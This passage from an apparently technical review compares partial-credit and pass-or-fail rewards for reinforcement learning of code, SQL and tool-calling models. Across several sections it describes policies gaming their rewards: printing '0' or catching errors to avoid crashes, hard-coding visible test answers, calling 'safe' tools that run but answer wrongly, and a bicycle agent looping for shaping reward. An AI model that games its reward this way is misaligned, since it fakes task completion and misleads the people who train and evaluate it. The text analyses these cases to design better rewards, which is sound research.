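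The same project shows that a policy can sometimes learn from a pass-or-fail reward even when it almost never succeeds at first. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved the Fortran versions of the training problems in only 0.09% of attempts. If those successes were spread evenly, about 3% of groups of 32 attempts would contain one. The reward stayed at zero for the first several steps, but over the whole run 6.64% of the programs were correct. The model's score on LiveCodeBench in Fortran rose from about 0% before training to 15% after.

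The training prompts helped the model with a paragraph of advice on Fortran, which the team left out of the test prompts. The recipe also failed to improve two smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, possibly because the problems were too hard for them. Partial credit might help such models, but the Lua experiment doesn't test this because Qwen3-4B could already solve some problems.

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, tried a longer scale on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The functional part of their reward rises from 0.2 for valid syntax to 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing anything, with up to 0.4 more for passing tests. In their pilot, the best model passed at least one test on only one of 20 prompts. They also did not train a model with a pass-or-fail reward for comparison, so the pilot can't show whether the scale helped.

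### A no-error term alongside tests

Rewarding code for running might be safer if code that also passes tests gets a higher reward. One team tested this with GDPO, the variant of GRPO that normalises each reward component separately before adding them. They trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 coding problems for 400 steps.

Their first reward had two components. One was the share of tests that the program passed. The other gave 1 for a response within a target length, but only if the program passed every test. The second reward added an execution term, which gave 1 for any program that ran without a compile error or runtime error. Under GDPO, the results were:

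| Test set | Programs with errors: without / with the no-error term | Tests passed: without / with the no-error term |
|---|---|---|
| Apps | 23.5% / 18.8% | 68.3% / 67.8% |
| CodeContests | 13.2% / 2.5% | 65.8% / 65.6% |
| Codeforces | 5.6% / 1.8% | 71.2% / 69.4% |
| Taco | 36.2% / 28.0% | 48.4% / 45.1% |

The execution term reduced errors as intended, most clearly on CodeContests, where it removed about four fifths of them. But the test pass rate did not rise on any of the four sets, and on Taco it fell by 3.3 points. Many of the programs that stopped crashing must therefore have given wrong answers instead, unless other programs got worse at the same time. A program can avoid a crash without fixing the bug by catching every error and printing a default value.

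The drop in tests passed may not be a general effect. With ordinary GRPO, the same addition reduced errors on CodeContests from 14.1% to 3.9%, while the share of tests passed rose by 0.9 to 2.4 points on three of the sets and fell by 0.7 on Taco. The team reports a single figure for each combination, so some of these differences could be noise from training. It also reports the average share of tests passed, not the number of fully correct programs, which may have changed differently.

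In this setting, the policy could usually get more reward by attempting the problems than by writing programs that ran but ignored them, because DeepSeek-R1-7B already passed 47.3% of the tests on CodeContests before training. The Lua models, by contrast, could get more than the 0.2 only by producing a complete solution.

An execution term also partly duplicates the test reward, because a program has to run to pass the tests. The two-component reward had no execution term, but training with it under GDPO still reduced errors from 29.7% to 13.2% on CodeContests and from 27.8% to 5.6% on Codeforces. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues saw a similar drop in errors with pass-or-fail training in OCaml. They used a language model to label the bugs and found syntax errors in 55% of the original model's programs and 35% of the trained model's.

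Fewer crashes may still be useful, for instance in software that has to keep running. For other uses, replacing a crash with a wrong answer could make things worse, because a wrong answer is harder to notice.

### Why tests are harder to satisfy with a trivial program

Credit for running differs from credit for passing tests mainly in that it doesn't depend on the problem. A program that prints "0" runs without error on any problem, so a policy can learn to write it without using the prompt. The same program passes a test only if the correct output is 0. Countdown's tag rule is also the same for every problem, while its number rule depends on the problem.

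Tests don't remove the problem completely. If every answer is yes or no, a program that always prints "yes" will pass about half of the tests. A policy can also copy expected outputs if it can see them. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues gave partial credit to programs that passed only the public tests, which competition problems usually include as examples in the prompt. The models were very likely to learn to hard-code the answers to those tests.

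Hidden tests make copying much harder, but they can still reward the wrong approach. A slow algorithm may pass every small test and time out on the large ones. The policy would have to replace the algorithm to pass those, even though the program already earns most of the available credit.

### Credit for each test passed

Agentica and Together AI report that they trained DeepCoder, a coding model with 14 billion parameters, on 24,000 problems. A program earned its reward only if it passed all the sampled tests. For problems with many tests, the reward used the 15 hardest, according to The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B* explains that the developers avoided partial credit because it could lead to "reward hacking", or collecting reward without doing the task.

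Judging by these accounts, the choice of a pass-or-fail reward was a precaution and did not rest on a published comparison. DeepCoder reached 60.6% on LiveCodeBench, so this kind of reward can produce a strong coding model, but we can't tell from that score how the model would have done with partial credit.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, made this comparison directly. They trained three models on 3,521 problems, either with a pass-or-fail reward or with the *pass rate*, meaning the fraction of tests that the program passed. Each run lasted 768 steps with 16 rollouts per problem, and all other settings stayed the same. They then measured pass@1, the chance that one program passes every test, and pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 does. Across 403 test problems, the results were:

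| Model and algorithm | Pass@1: pass-or-fail / pass rate | Pass@16: pass-or-fail / pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, GRPO | 40.6% / 40.9% | 57.6% / 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, RLOO | 41.0% / 40.8% | 58.8% / 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% / 44.2% | 59.1% / 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9% / 22.8% | 30.5% / 28.8% |

Pass@1 was nearly the same in three of the four comparisons and lower with the pass-rate reward for Qwen3-4B. Pass@16 was about 2 points lower with the pass-rate reward in all four. That is a difference of about eight problems, which would be easy to dismiss if it had appeared in only one comparison.

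The pass-rate reward sped up early learning for DeepSeek-R1-7B under GRPO, but the advantage shrank as training went on and was weaker from the start under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the differences between partly correct programs when complete solutions are scarce.

The two rewards also led the model to solve almost the same training problems. For DeepSeek-R1-7B under GRPO, both versions solved the same 2,650 problems and failed on the same 774. They differed on only 97, with one solving 52 and the other 45. If partial credit had let the model solve a class of problems that pass-or-fail training couldn't, that split should have been much less even.

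Two refinements made little difference. Giving more weight to harder tests produced 40.4% pass@1 and 55.3% pass@16. Using the pass rate for the first 256 steps and pass-or-fail for the rest produced 40.6% and 57.8%, almost exactly the same as using pass-or-fail throughout.

#### Why the extra signal did not help

The pass-rate reward gave the policy plenty of distinctions to learn from. Among groups where scores differed, 77.5% contained at least three different scores. Li and colleagues therefore examined whether the resulting updates moved the policy towards correct programs.

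They took an early version of the policy and selected 392 problems on which its whole group of programs had failed. For each problem they obtained a correct program $y^*$ from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They then made one small update using the failed programs $y_i$ and their pass-rate advantages $A_i$:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \sum_i A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The effect on the correct program is the change in its log-probability:

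$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y^* \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

For a small step, this is approximately

$$\Delta \approx \eta \sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

The dot product is positive if making a failed program more likely also makes the correct one more likely. A failed program therefore helps only if its dot product has the same sign as its advantage.

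$\Delta$ was close to zero when the group contained only failures. Examined one at a time, some failures raised the probability of the correct program and others lowered it, so their effects largely cancelled. When the team added a rewritten version of the correct program to the group, $\Delta$ became clearly positive under either reward.

They traced this conflict to how the pass rate ranks failures. DeepSeek-R1 compared each failed program with the correct one and labelled the mistake. Some programs used the right approach and needed only a small repair, while others used a different or inefficient algorithm or were fitted to the tests. In one example, the task was to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. A program that divided very large integers passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, and it scored higher than a more promising program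 with a logical error.

For 318 of the 392 problems, some failed programs took a dead-end approach and others were repairable. For 116 of those 318, the best-scoring dead-end program had a higher pass rate than the best-scoring repairable one. For 225 of the 392 problems, at least one dead-end program had a positive advantage while at least one repairable program had a negative one.

This explanation is plausible, but the measurements are indirect. The probability of one solution from another model can stay flat even if the policy moves towards a different correct solution. The analysis also covers only single updates from one early checkpoint, and a language model assigned the labels. In 202 of the 318 mixed groups, the best repairable program scored at least as high as the best dead end, so the pass rate contains some information about which failures are closer to a solution.

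#### A reward that stops at the first failure

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, found a clear benefit from partial credit, using a different way to count tests. If $k$ is the number of tests that a program passes before its first failure and $T$ is the total number of tests, their reward is

$$R = \left(\frac{k}{T}\right)^2$$

The squared reward, $(k/T)^2$, where $k$ is the number of tests passed out of $T$, was compared with the linear version, $k/T$, and with pass-or-fail. Squaring gives little reward for the first few tests passed. With ten tests, passing the first adds 0.01 to the reward, and passing the tenth after the other nine adds 0.19.

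Squaring also changes the advantages because it does more than rescale the scores. For four failed programs, they are:

| Tests passed before first failure | Linear: score | Linear: advantage | Squared: score | Squared: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 | -1.34 | 0 | -1.00 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.3 | -0.45 | 0.09 | -0.71 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.6 | +0.45 | 0.36 | +0.14 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.9 | +1.34 | 0.81 | +1.57 |

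The squared reward concentrates the positive updates on the program that passed the most tests. Another program, which passed six, gets less than a third of the advantage it would get under a linear reward.

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B, with GRPO and eight rollouts per prompt. The table gives its accuracy with a single attempt on two versions of LiveCodeBench:

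| Reward | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.65% | 55.21% |
| Pass-or-fail | 64.22% | 55.36% |
| Linear | 68.23% | 59.86% |
| Squared | 70.40% | 61.57% |

The ranking was the same when the model could revise its program over up to 16 rounds. In that setting, the squared reward reached 75.97% and 67.82%, while the pass-or-fail reward left the model slightly less accurate than before training.

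Fu and colleagues argue that the squared reward works better because it makes the policy less likely to stop improving once it passes the early tests. The evidence for squaring is weaker than the evidence for partial credit in general. Squaring improved on the linear reward by 2.2 and 1.7 points, which is less than the largest difference between the three pass-or-fail runs in *Agnostics* (3.1 points). Fu and colleagues averaged each result over 16 evaluation runs, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs.

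Their result seems to contradict the one from Li and colleagues, but the two studies differ in at least two relevant ways. First, the linear reward in *RefineRL* counts only the tests passed before the first failure, while the ordinary pass rate counts every test passed. If a problem has ten tests and each correct output is randomly yes or no, a program that always prints "yes" earns an average of 0.5 under the pass rate, about 0.1 under the linear reward, and about 0.03 under the squared one. Stopping at the first failure therefore removes most of the credit for lucky guesses. However, it also makes the order of the tests matter, so a nearly correct program that fails only the first test earns nothing.

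Second, a pass-or-fail reward probably gave the policy less to learn from in *RefineRL*. If a policy solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no success 66% of the time, compared with 44% for the groups of 16 that Li and colleagues used. In addition, almost half of the prompts in *RefineRL* asked the model to improve one of its own programs, and most of those programs were wrong. Fu and colleagues note that successful corrections were rare when the prompt didn't identify the failure.

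Neither study tested the other's partial reward, so the benefit in *RefineRL* could come from how it counts tests, the difficulty of its prompts, or both.

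## Do several partial rewards beat one final check in database queries and tool calls?

Database queries and tool calls are short programs, and their training data usually includes a reference answer that shows both the right result and one way to get it. A reward function can therefore compare the policy's output with the reference piece by piece, as well as check whether the output runs and what it returns. Researchers disagree about whether the piece-by-piece comparisons help.

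### Two rewards for database queries

A text-to-SQL model takes a database and a question in ordinary language, and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for relational databases. The usual outcome term is *execution match*, which compares the results of running the model's query and a reference query on the same database. Most of the systems below were tested on BIRD, a benchmark of 12,751 question-query pairs over 95 real databases (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026, *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*).

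*Reasoning-SQL* (Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues, 2025) adds four more terms to execution match. Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, describe its reward as a weighted sum, which can be written

$$R = w_1 M + w_2 S + w_3 N + w_4 V + w_5 J$$

where each $w$ is a weight and $M$ is execution match. The schema term $S$ measures how far the two queries use the same tables and columns, and the n-gram term $N$ measures how many pairs of neighbouring tokens they share. The syntax term $V$ checks that the query is valid SQL, and $J$ is a language model's judgment.

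*Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), from the database company Snowflake, rewards execution alone. According to Nair and colleagues, its developers deliberately avoided other reward terms, citing unstable training.

The longer formula is attractive because it gives credit for near misses. Suppose the question is how many students are female, and the reference query is "SELECT COUNT(*) FROM students WHERE gender = 'F'". A query that uses 'Female' instead of 'F' matches no rows, so execution match gives it 0, the same score as a query about a table that doesn't exist. The schema term gives it full marks because it uses the right table and column. The n-gram term gives it 0.75 because the two queries share 6 of their 8 distinct token pairs.

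The same terms can also lower the score of a correct query. If the model gets the right count in an unusual way, such as by summing a column of ones and zeros, its query shares fewer token pairs with the reference than the wrong query does.

#### Why the published scores do not settle the dispute

*Progress-SQL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a score of 64.0% on BIRD's development set for Reasoning-SQL. It reports that its own method, which uses a different set of partial rewards, scores 64.3% with a majority vote over eight sampled queries but 62.6% with a single query. Both systems start from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model.

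Training data and preparation also matter a lot. SQL-R1, another 7-billion-parameter system, scores 59.8% in the table by Zhang and colleagues, who retrained it without the usual supervised fine-tuning on SQL. Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST-SQL*, list it at 66.6%, also with voting. Since these two scores for the same system differ by 6.8 points, we can't infer anything about the rewards of two systems from a 0.3-point gap between them.

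A simple execution reward can produce a useful model. Jian and colleagues list results on 135 hard questions from another benchmark, Spider 2.0. A pipeline called OpenSearchSQL answered 4.4% of them with a general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B model and 14.1% with Arctic's 7-billion-parameter model. TRUST-SQL's 8-billion-parameter model, trained with a more elaborate reward, answered 14.8%, or one more question than the pipeline with Arctic's model. Its task was also harder because it had to find the relevant tables itself.

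### Comparisons that change the reward

Experiments that change the reward within one system are more informative. Dai, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *ReEx-SQL*, let a model try out queries on the database before it commits to a final one, and trained it with GRPO on five terms:

- format, worth 1 if the response follows the template exactly;
- exact match, worth 1 if the final query is identical to the reference;
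- execution, worth 1 if the query runs and another 1 if its result is right;
- entity match, the share of the reference's tables and columns that the query uses;
- exploration, which gives a wrong final query more credit the more trial queries came before it, and gives nothing if any trial query repeats another.

With their basic weights, the model scored 60.9% on BIRD. They then removed four of the terms one at a time:

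| Removed term | BIRD accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Exploration | 59.2% |
| Exact match | 58.0% |
| Entity match | 57.8% |
| Execution | 54.4% |

Every removal of a reward term lowered the score, which favours the longer formula. But changing the weights while keeping all five terms also moved the score, from 60.9% to as much as 63.4%. Removing a term also changes the balance among the others, so part of each loss may come from a worse balance. Dai and colleagues report no run with execution match alone, which is the comparison needed to test whether several partial rewards beat one final check.

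Their reward also gives a lot of credit to wrong queries. With the basic weights, one that runs, uses all the right tables and columns, and follows several trial queries earns about 4.3 of a possible 6.6 points. The policy still learned to write correct queries.

#### Adding a schema term to an execution reward

Jian and colleagues made nearly the missing comparison. In their setting, the model doesn't see the structure of the database in advance. It has to look up tables and columns, propose the ones it needs, and then write its query. The execution reward gives 1 for the right result and 0.2 for any other query that runs, so even the simpler reward includes some partial credit. The schema reward gives 1 if the proposed tables and columns are exactly those in the reference query. Their results on BIRD were:

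| Use of the schema reward | BIRD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Not used | 60.9% |
| Added to the execution reward with weight 0.25 | 58.7% |
| Applied only up to the proposal of tables and columns, weight 0.25 | 64.5% |
| Same, weight 0.375 | 54.2% |

Adding the extra information to the total reward lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, while applying the same information only to the part of the rollout it concerned raised accuracy by 3.6 points. These differences amount to about 34 and 55 of BIRD's 1,534 development questions. The team reports one figure per setting, so the smaller difference could be noise.

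The loss is puzzling because the schema reward, in its default form, is given only if the final result is correct, so it can't reward a wrong query. It may cause the loss by penalising correct ones. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct, but four propose exactly the reference's columns and four propose one too many. With execution match alone, all eight have an advantage of zero. With the extra 0.25 from the schema reward, standard GRPO gives the first four +1 and the others -1, which makes four correct queries less likely. When the reward applies only up to the proposal, it penalises the extra column but not the query.

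In another variant, the policy received schema credit whether or not its final query was right. Accuracy fell to 52.7%, and the average rollout grew from 5.6 to 6.7 turns. Jian and colleagues conclude that this reward encouraged redundant exploration.

#### Rewarding improvement between attempts

Zhang and colleagues allow the policy up to four attempts per question during training. If a query is wrong, a program compares it with the reference query and lists the clauses that differ, such as a missing join (a join combines rows from two tables). At test time, the policy gets only one attempt and no such feedback.

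The reward has four parts:

- 0.5 for the right format.
- 0.5 if the first and last queries both run, 0.25 if only the last one does, and -0.25 if only the first one does.
- 2 for a right result at the first attempt, halved for each further attempt.
- The increase in similarity to the reference between the first and last queries, or -0.25 if there is none. Similarity is the average of a structural score and a score for shared token pairs.

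The table shows the effect of changing the reward. The last column reports a stricter test, which runs each query on several versions of the database to catch results that are right by coincidence.

| Variant | BIRD | Spider | Spider, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 64.3% | 87.1% | 80.9% |
| Single attempt, no reward for improvement | 61.2% | 84.8% | 76.9% |
| No structural similarity | 61.6% | 85.5% | 78.4% |
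| No shared token pairs | 62.1% | 85.9% | 78.8% |
| No reward for running | 63.1% | 86.5% | 78.1% |
| No halving for later attempts | 47.5% | 61.3% | 56.5% |

The single-attempt variant still gives partial credit, 0.5 for format and 0.5 for running, so this table doesn't include a pure outcome reward either. The variant also lacks the feedback from the reference, which may account for some of its 3.1-point deficit on BIRD.

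Without the halving, the model scored below the 52.3% it had reached on BIRD before training. Zhang and colleagues explain that late corrections then earn as much as early ones, so the policy relies on feedback that it won't have at test time. Their published formula suggests a stronger incentive, because the policy gets more reward for making a mistake first and then correcting it. A query that is right at the first attempt shows no improvement, so it earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 - 0.25 = 2.75. Without the halving, a wrong but runnable query followed by a correction earns 3 plus the improvement. With the halving, the same sequence earns 2 plus the improvement, which exceeds 2.75 only if the improvement is more than 0.75.

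### Mistakes that do not change the result

Nair and colleagues make a more theoretical case for extra terms. For a reward $R$ and a type of error $e$, they define the reward's sensitivity to that error as

$$\mathrm{RES}(R,e) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ present}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ absent}]\,\right|$$

that is, the difference between the average reward of queries with the error and of queries without it. If the difference is zero and the baseline is the average reward, queries with the error have the same average advantage as queries without it, namely zero. The expected update then has no component aimed at removing the error. The error can still become rarer if it tends to occur together with something that the reward does penalise.

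The main example is an unnecessary join. A query that counts female students may join a courses table it doesn't need and still return the right count. Execution match gives this query a score of 1, even though the join slows it down and could break it if somebody later changes the courses table.

They simulated this with a toy policy that learns only two numbers, the probability of a wrong filter and the probability of a bad join. When bad joins never changed the result, GRPO with execution match left them at their initial rate of 20% after 2,000 steps, while the rate of wrong filters fell to 0.4%. When 30% of the bad joins changed the result, their rate fell to 5.4% after 500 steps. Adding terms that detected both kinds of error lowered it to 2.1%, or to 3.3% if the detectors were often wrong.

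The simulation confirms the algebra but doesn't show how a language model would behave, because the team didn't train one. Its figures on real errors come from systems that prompt Claude 3.5 Sonnet and use no reinforcement learning. A detector for unnecessary joins flagged 5% to 12% of queries in these systems, and many of those flags were wrong.

The argument also can't explain a higher score on BIRD, because BIRD itself measures accuracy by comparing results. A model that stopped writing unnecessary joins would score the same. The improvement should show up in tests of speed, or in tests on several versions of a database if the unnecessary joins change the results on some of them.

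The Progress-SQL results partly fit this expectation. When Zhang and colleagues removed the structural score, accuracy on Spider fell by 1.6 points on the ordinary test and 2.5 on the stricter one. Removing the score for shared token pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 and 2.1 points. But removing the reward for queries that run lowered it by 0.6 and 2.8 points, and that reward doesn't distinguish a right result from a coincidence, so the larger drops on the stricter test may have another cause.

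### Four checks on a chain of tool calls

In a tool call, the model writes the name of a function and its arguments, and a program runs the function. Many requests need a chain of calls. For example, to list cars for sale nearby, the model has to get the user's location, pass it to a function that finds dealerships, and pass those dealerships to a function that lists their cars.

Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, score the whole chain with four terms:

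$$R = \frac{R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{schema}} + R_{\text{exec}} + R_{\text{answer}}}{10}$$

- **Format** is worth 1 if the program can parse the calls. If it can't, the total is 0.
- **Schema** is worth up to 3. Here a schema is the published description of a tool, with its parameters and their types. Valid tool names earn 1, correct parameters 1, and correct types 1, with 0.25 off for each mismatch in the parameters or types. An invalid tool name reduces the whole term to 0.
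- **Execution** is worth 1 if every call runs without an error, and otherwise 0.
- **Answer** is worth 5 if the final output is right.

None of these terms compares the calls with a reference chain. Two valid chains that reach the right answer therefore get the same score.

The team trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with this reward and with versions that left out some terms. They tested it on DepthBench, a benchmark they built from 163 simulated tools. DepthBench sorts questions by the length of their longest chain of tool calls, and the test questions use tools that don't appear in training.

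| Reward | Overall | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 and 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and answer | 66.15% | 94.38% | 1.25% | 3.33% | 0% | 0% |
| With execution added | 63.58% | 87.29% | 12.63% | 6.67% | 2.22% | 0% |
| With schema added | 71.28% | 95.21% | 14.74% | 20.00% | 22.22% | 0% |
| All four | 98.57% | 99.38% | 97.89% | 100% | 93.33% | 90% |

This is the largest effect of partial rewards in any experiment discussed so far. It depends on combining the terms, since the execution term alone lowered overall accuracy and the schema term alone added only 5 points.

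Judging from the percentages, 480 of the 766 test questions need a single call, while only ten need five steps and ten need six. The overall score therefore mostly measures performance on single calls. Adding the execution term lowered that score because the model answered about 34 fewer single-call questions correctly, although it answered about 14 more of the longer ones.

#### The retreat to safe tools

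Kulkarni and colleagues read samples from training and found that, when the reward had an execution term but no schema term, the policy sent most requests to a few "safe" tools that reliably run. It earned the execution reward but gave wrong answers, much like the Lua models that printed "0" to get credit for finishing without an error.

At least by the end of training, the model can't have relied on safe tools as widely as that description suggests. It answered 87% of single-call questions correctly, which it couldn't have done by calling only a few safe tools. It failed on 217 of the 235 questions that needed a chain of calls, so perhaps it used safe tools mainly on those.

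It is also unclear why the schema term would stop the retreat, since it checks whether a call is valid for the chosen tool, not whether the tool is relevant. For example, a tool that returns the current time needs no arguments, so a call to it passes the format, schema and execution checks whatever the question was.

#### Results on other benchmarks

The team also tested its models on version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). One part of this benchmark covers conversations with several turns, and another contains requests that none of the available tools can meet, so the model should make no call.

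| Reward | Overall | Several turns | No suitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 64.31% | 33.38% | 79.08% |
| Format and answer | 66.30% | 34.00% | 83.56% |
| All four terms | 68.92% | 39.12% | 87.65% |

The order is the same as on DepthBench, but the lead over the simpler reward shrinks from 32 points to 2.6. The choice of training questions made a bigger difference. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained with all four terms on adapted versions of two larger public datasets, ToolACE and xLAM, the model reached only 64.66% and 63.02% on BFCL, about the same as with no training. Those datasets have no working tools, so the team simulated the tool results and judged the calls by comparing them with reference answers. These runs are therefore a weaker test of the reward, but they show that the four terms don't guarantee a gain.

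### What happens when a reward follows one reference path

ToolRL, a 2025 method by Qian and colleagues, also gives graded credit for tool calls, but it compares them with an annotated reference chain. This is a problem because a request may have several good chains. To find Japanese restaurants in San Diego rated above 4.2, for example, a model can filter by cuisine and then by rating, or in the reverse order.

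If the annotator happened to filter by cuisine first, a comparison that takes order into account gives the reverse order a lower score. GRPO would then make the reverse order less likely even in a group where every rollout has the right answer, much as it could penalise correct queries for an extra column in TRUST-SQL. If annotators always used the same order, the policy could learn it without losing accuracy, but if they chose arbitrarily, the updates would push the policy toward different orders on different questions.

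Kulkarni and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with ToolRL's reward on their own data. The model scored 67.49% overall on DepthBench but 0% at five and six steps, and they blame the reward's penalty on valid alternatives to the reference chain. Their ablation gives some reason to doubt this explanation. A model trained with format, schema and answer terms, and no reference chain, solved about 39 of the 235 longer questions, compared with 38 for ToolRL, and also solved none at five or six steps. The two models could therefore have failed for the same reason, unrelated to the penalty.

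On BFCL, the model trained with ToolRL's reward scored 37.27%, far below the untrained model. It got 0.81% on requests with no suitable tool, so it almost always made a call when it should have made none. A penalty on alternative paths can't explain this, because such a request has only one right response. On similar questions in DepthBench, the same model was right 92% of the time. This training run transferred badly to BFCL, and the result may be weak evidence about ToolRL as its developers used it.

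The four-term reward also scores higher on NestFUL, a benchmark of nested calls, by 68.4% to 47.6%. The team gives no NestFUL result for the format-and-answer reward, so this is evidence for one kind of partial credit over another, but not for partial credit in general.

### Why did half credit for a wrong answer not trap the policy?

With all four terms, a chain of valid calls that run but give the wrong answer earns 5 points out of 10. A policy could earn that much by calling a tool for the current time in response to every question. The Lua models stopped at a much smaller partial reward, 0.2 out of 1 for code that ran. Kulkarni and colleagues don't test why their policy learned to do more than collect partial credit, but their results suggest several hypotheses.

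The weight of the answer reward determines how far a correct rollout scores above the rest of its group. Suppose that in a group of eight, one rollout is correct, three run but give a wrong answer, and four fail because of one wrong parameter name. The table compares the actual reward with a version in which the answer is worth only 1 point.

| Rollout | Number | Answer worth 5: score | Advantage | Answer worth 1: score | Advantage |
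|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 10 | +2.53 | 6 | +1.85 |
| Runs, wrong answer | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | +0.62 |
| Wrong parameter name | 4 | 3.75 | -0.63 | 3.75 | -0.93 |

When a correct answer earns 5 points, one success in a group is enough to stop rewarding wrong answers that run with a positive advantage. With 1 point, the policy would still learn to produce them. This fits the team's report that with lower weights, the model learned to satisfy the other checks without answering correctly, and training then stalled. But the weight can't help in a group with no correct answers, because the best-scoring failures still get positive advantages.

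Such groups may have been less common than in other tasks, because there are few valid calls to search through. In one example from the project, the prompt offers four tools. A policy that always wrote valid calls and picked two different tools at random would have 12 possible ordered pairs. If only one pair were right, a group of eight rollouts would contain it about half the time. The execution and schema terms would then work like the number rule in Countdown, by narrowing the choice until the outcome term had correct rollouts to reinforce. Rewarding Lua programs for running doesn't narrow the choice like this, because there is no limit to the number of programs that run.

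The model may also have known how to solve most of the questions already. Without examples, untrained Qwen3-8B solved none of the questions that needed a chain of calls. With three examples in its prompt, it solved 72% of those with two steps and 50% of those with six. Its overall score with the examples was 79.56%, higher than training achieved with any of the rewards that lacked a term. Much of what the model lacked was therefore probably the notation for passing one call's result to the next, which format, schema and execution checks are well suited to teach. In that case, the jump from 66% to 99% shows that partial rewards can bring out an existing ability, and they might not produce the same jump on a task the model couldn't already do.

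Half credit also seems to have held the policy back for a while. The team used a variant called batch-normalised GRPO for its main runs, but also trained a model with standard GRPO and all four reward terms. That model's average reward stayed between 0.72 and 0.75 from about step 100 to step 350, and rose sharply only after step 400. If nearly all its calls were valid during the plateau, it was answering between 44% and 50% of the training questions correctly and collecting half credit on the rest. It eventually reached 97.17% on DepthBench.

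That delay makes it harder to interpret the failures of the rewards with a missing term. The full reward succeeded under three different algorithms, with overall accuracy between 93% and 99%, so its success is unlikely to be due to chance. But the team reports only one run of 1,000 steps for each reward with a missing term. Those runs also levelled off, and a single run of each can't show whether they would have stayed there or made the jump later.

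## Why can partial credit stop a policy short of the full solution?

Partial credit can hold a policy back in two ways. Something other than solving the task may score higher on average, so the reward favours stopping short. Or solving the task may still score highest, but training first makes a halfway answer very likely, and it is then hard to shift the policy away from that answer.

The behaviour with the highest average reward is the *optimum*. If partial credit has changed the optimum, more training only brings the policy closer to the wrong behaviour. If the optimum is right, the policy can still get stuck before reaching it, depending on what it can already do and how the algorithm turns scores into updates.

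### Extra reward that leaves the optimum unchanged

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) gives an early example of partial credit changing the optimal policy. The agent had to learn to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When rewarded for progress towards the goal, the agent learned to ride in a loop, because every lap included a stretch towards the goal and earned the reward again.

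Suppose the agent gains 1 point for each metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for riding away. A lap that goes from 100 metres away to 90 and back gains 10 points, and the agent can repeat it forever. If the agent lost 1 point for each metre of retreat, the lap would gain nothing.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out a general form of this correction, known as potential-based shaping. It attaches a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state $s$ (a situation the agent can be in). In the notation of *Inverse RL*, a set of lecture notes, the extra reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$ is

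$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal.

Over a whole trajectory, meaning a sequence of states from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In the sum of the extra rewards along a trajectory, every potential between the first and the last cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If all finished states have a potential of 0, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every trajectory from the same start therefore gets the same total extra reward, so the best trajectory without it is still the best with it.

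Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the starting state is the prompt alone. Suppose the potential rises from 0 to 0.1 once the response contains its answer tags. The policy gains 0.1 on the token that completes the tags and loses 0.1 on the last token, when the potential returns to 0. The total is therefore 0, the same as for a response without tags. An ordinary format term adds the 0.1 without later subtracting it. Bonuses for other properties of the finished output are also never subtracted, so none of the rewards described so far has the form that guarantees an unchanged optimum.

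Replacing partial-credit rewards with potential-based ones would not help standard GRPO, because they add the same total to every response and GRPO cancels that total when it subtracts the group mean. Potential-based shaping is useful to algorithms that estimate how promising each intermediate state is, which GRPO does not do. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that for several such algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as starting from initial estimates based on the potential.

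### How far ahead is the correct answer?

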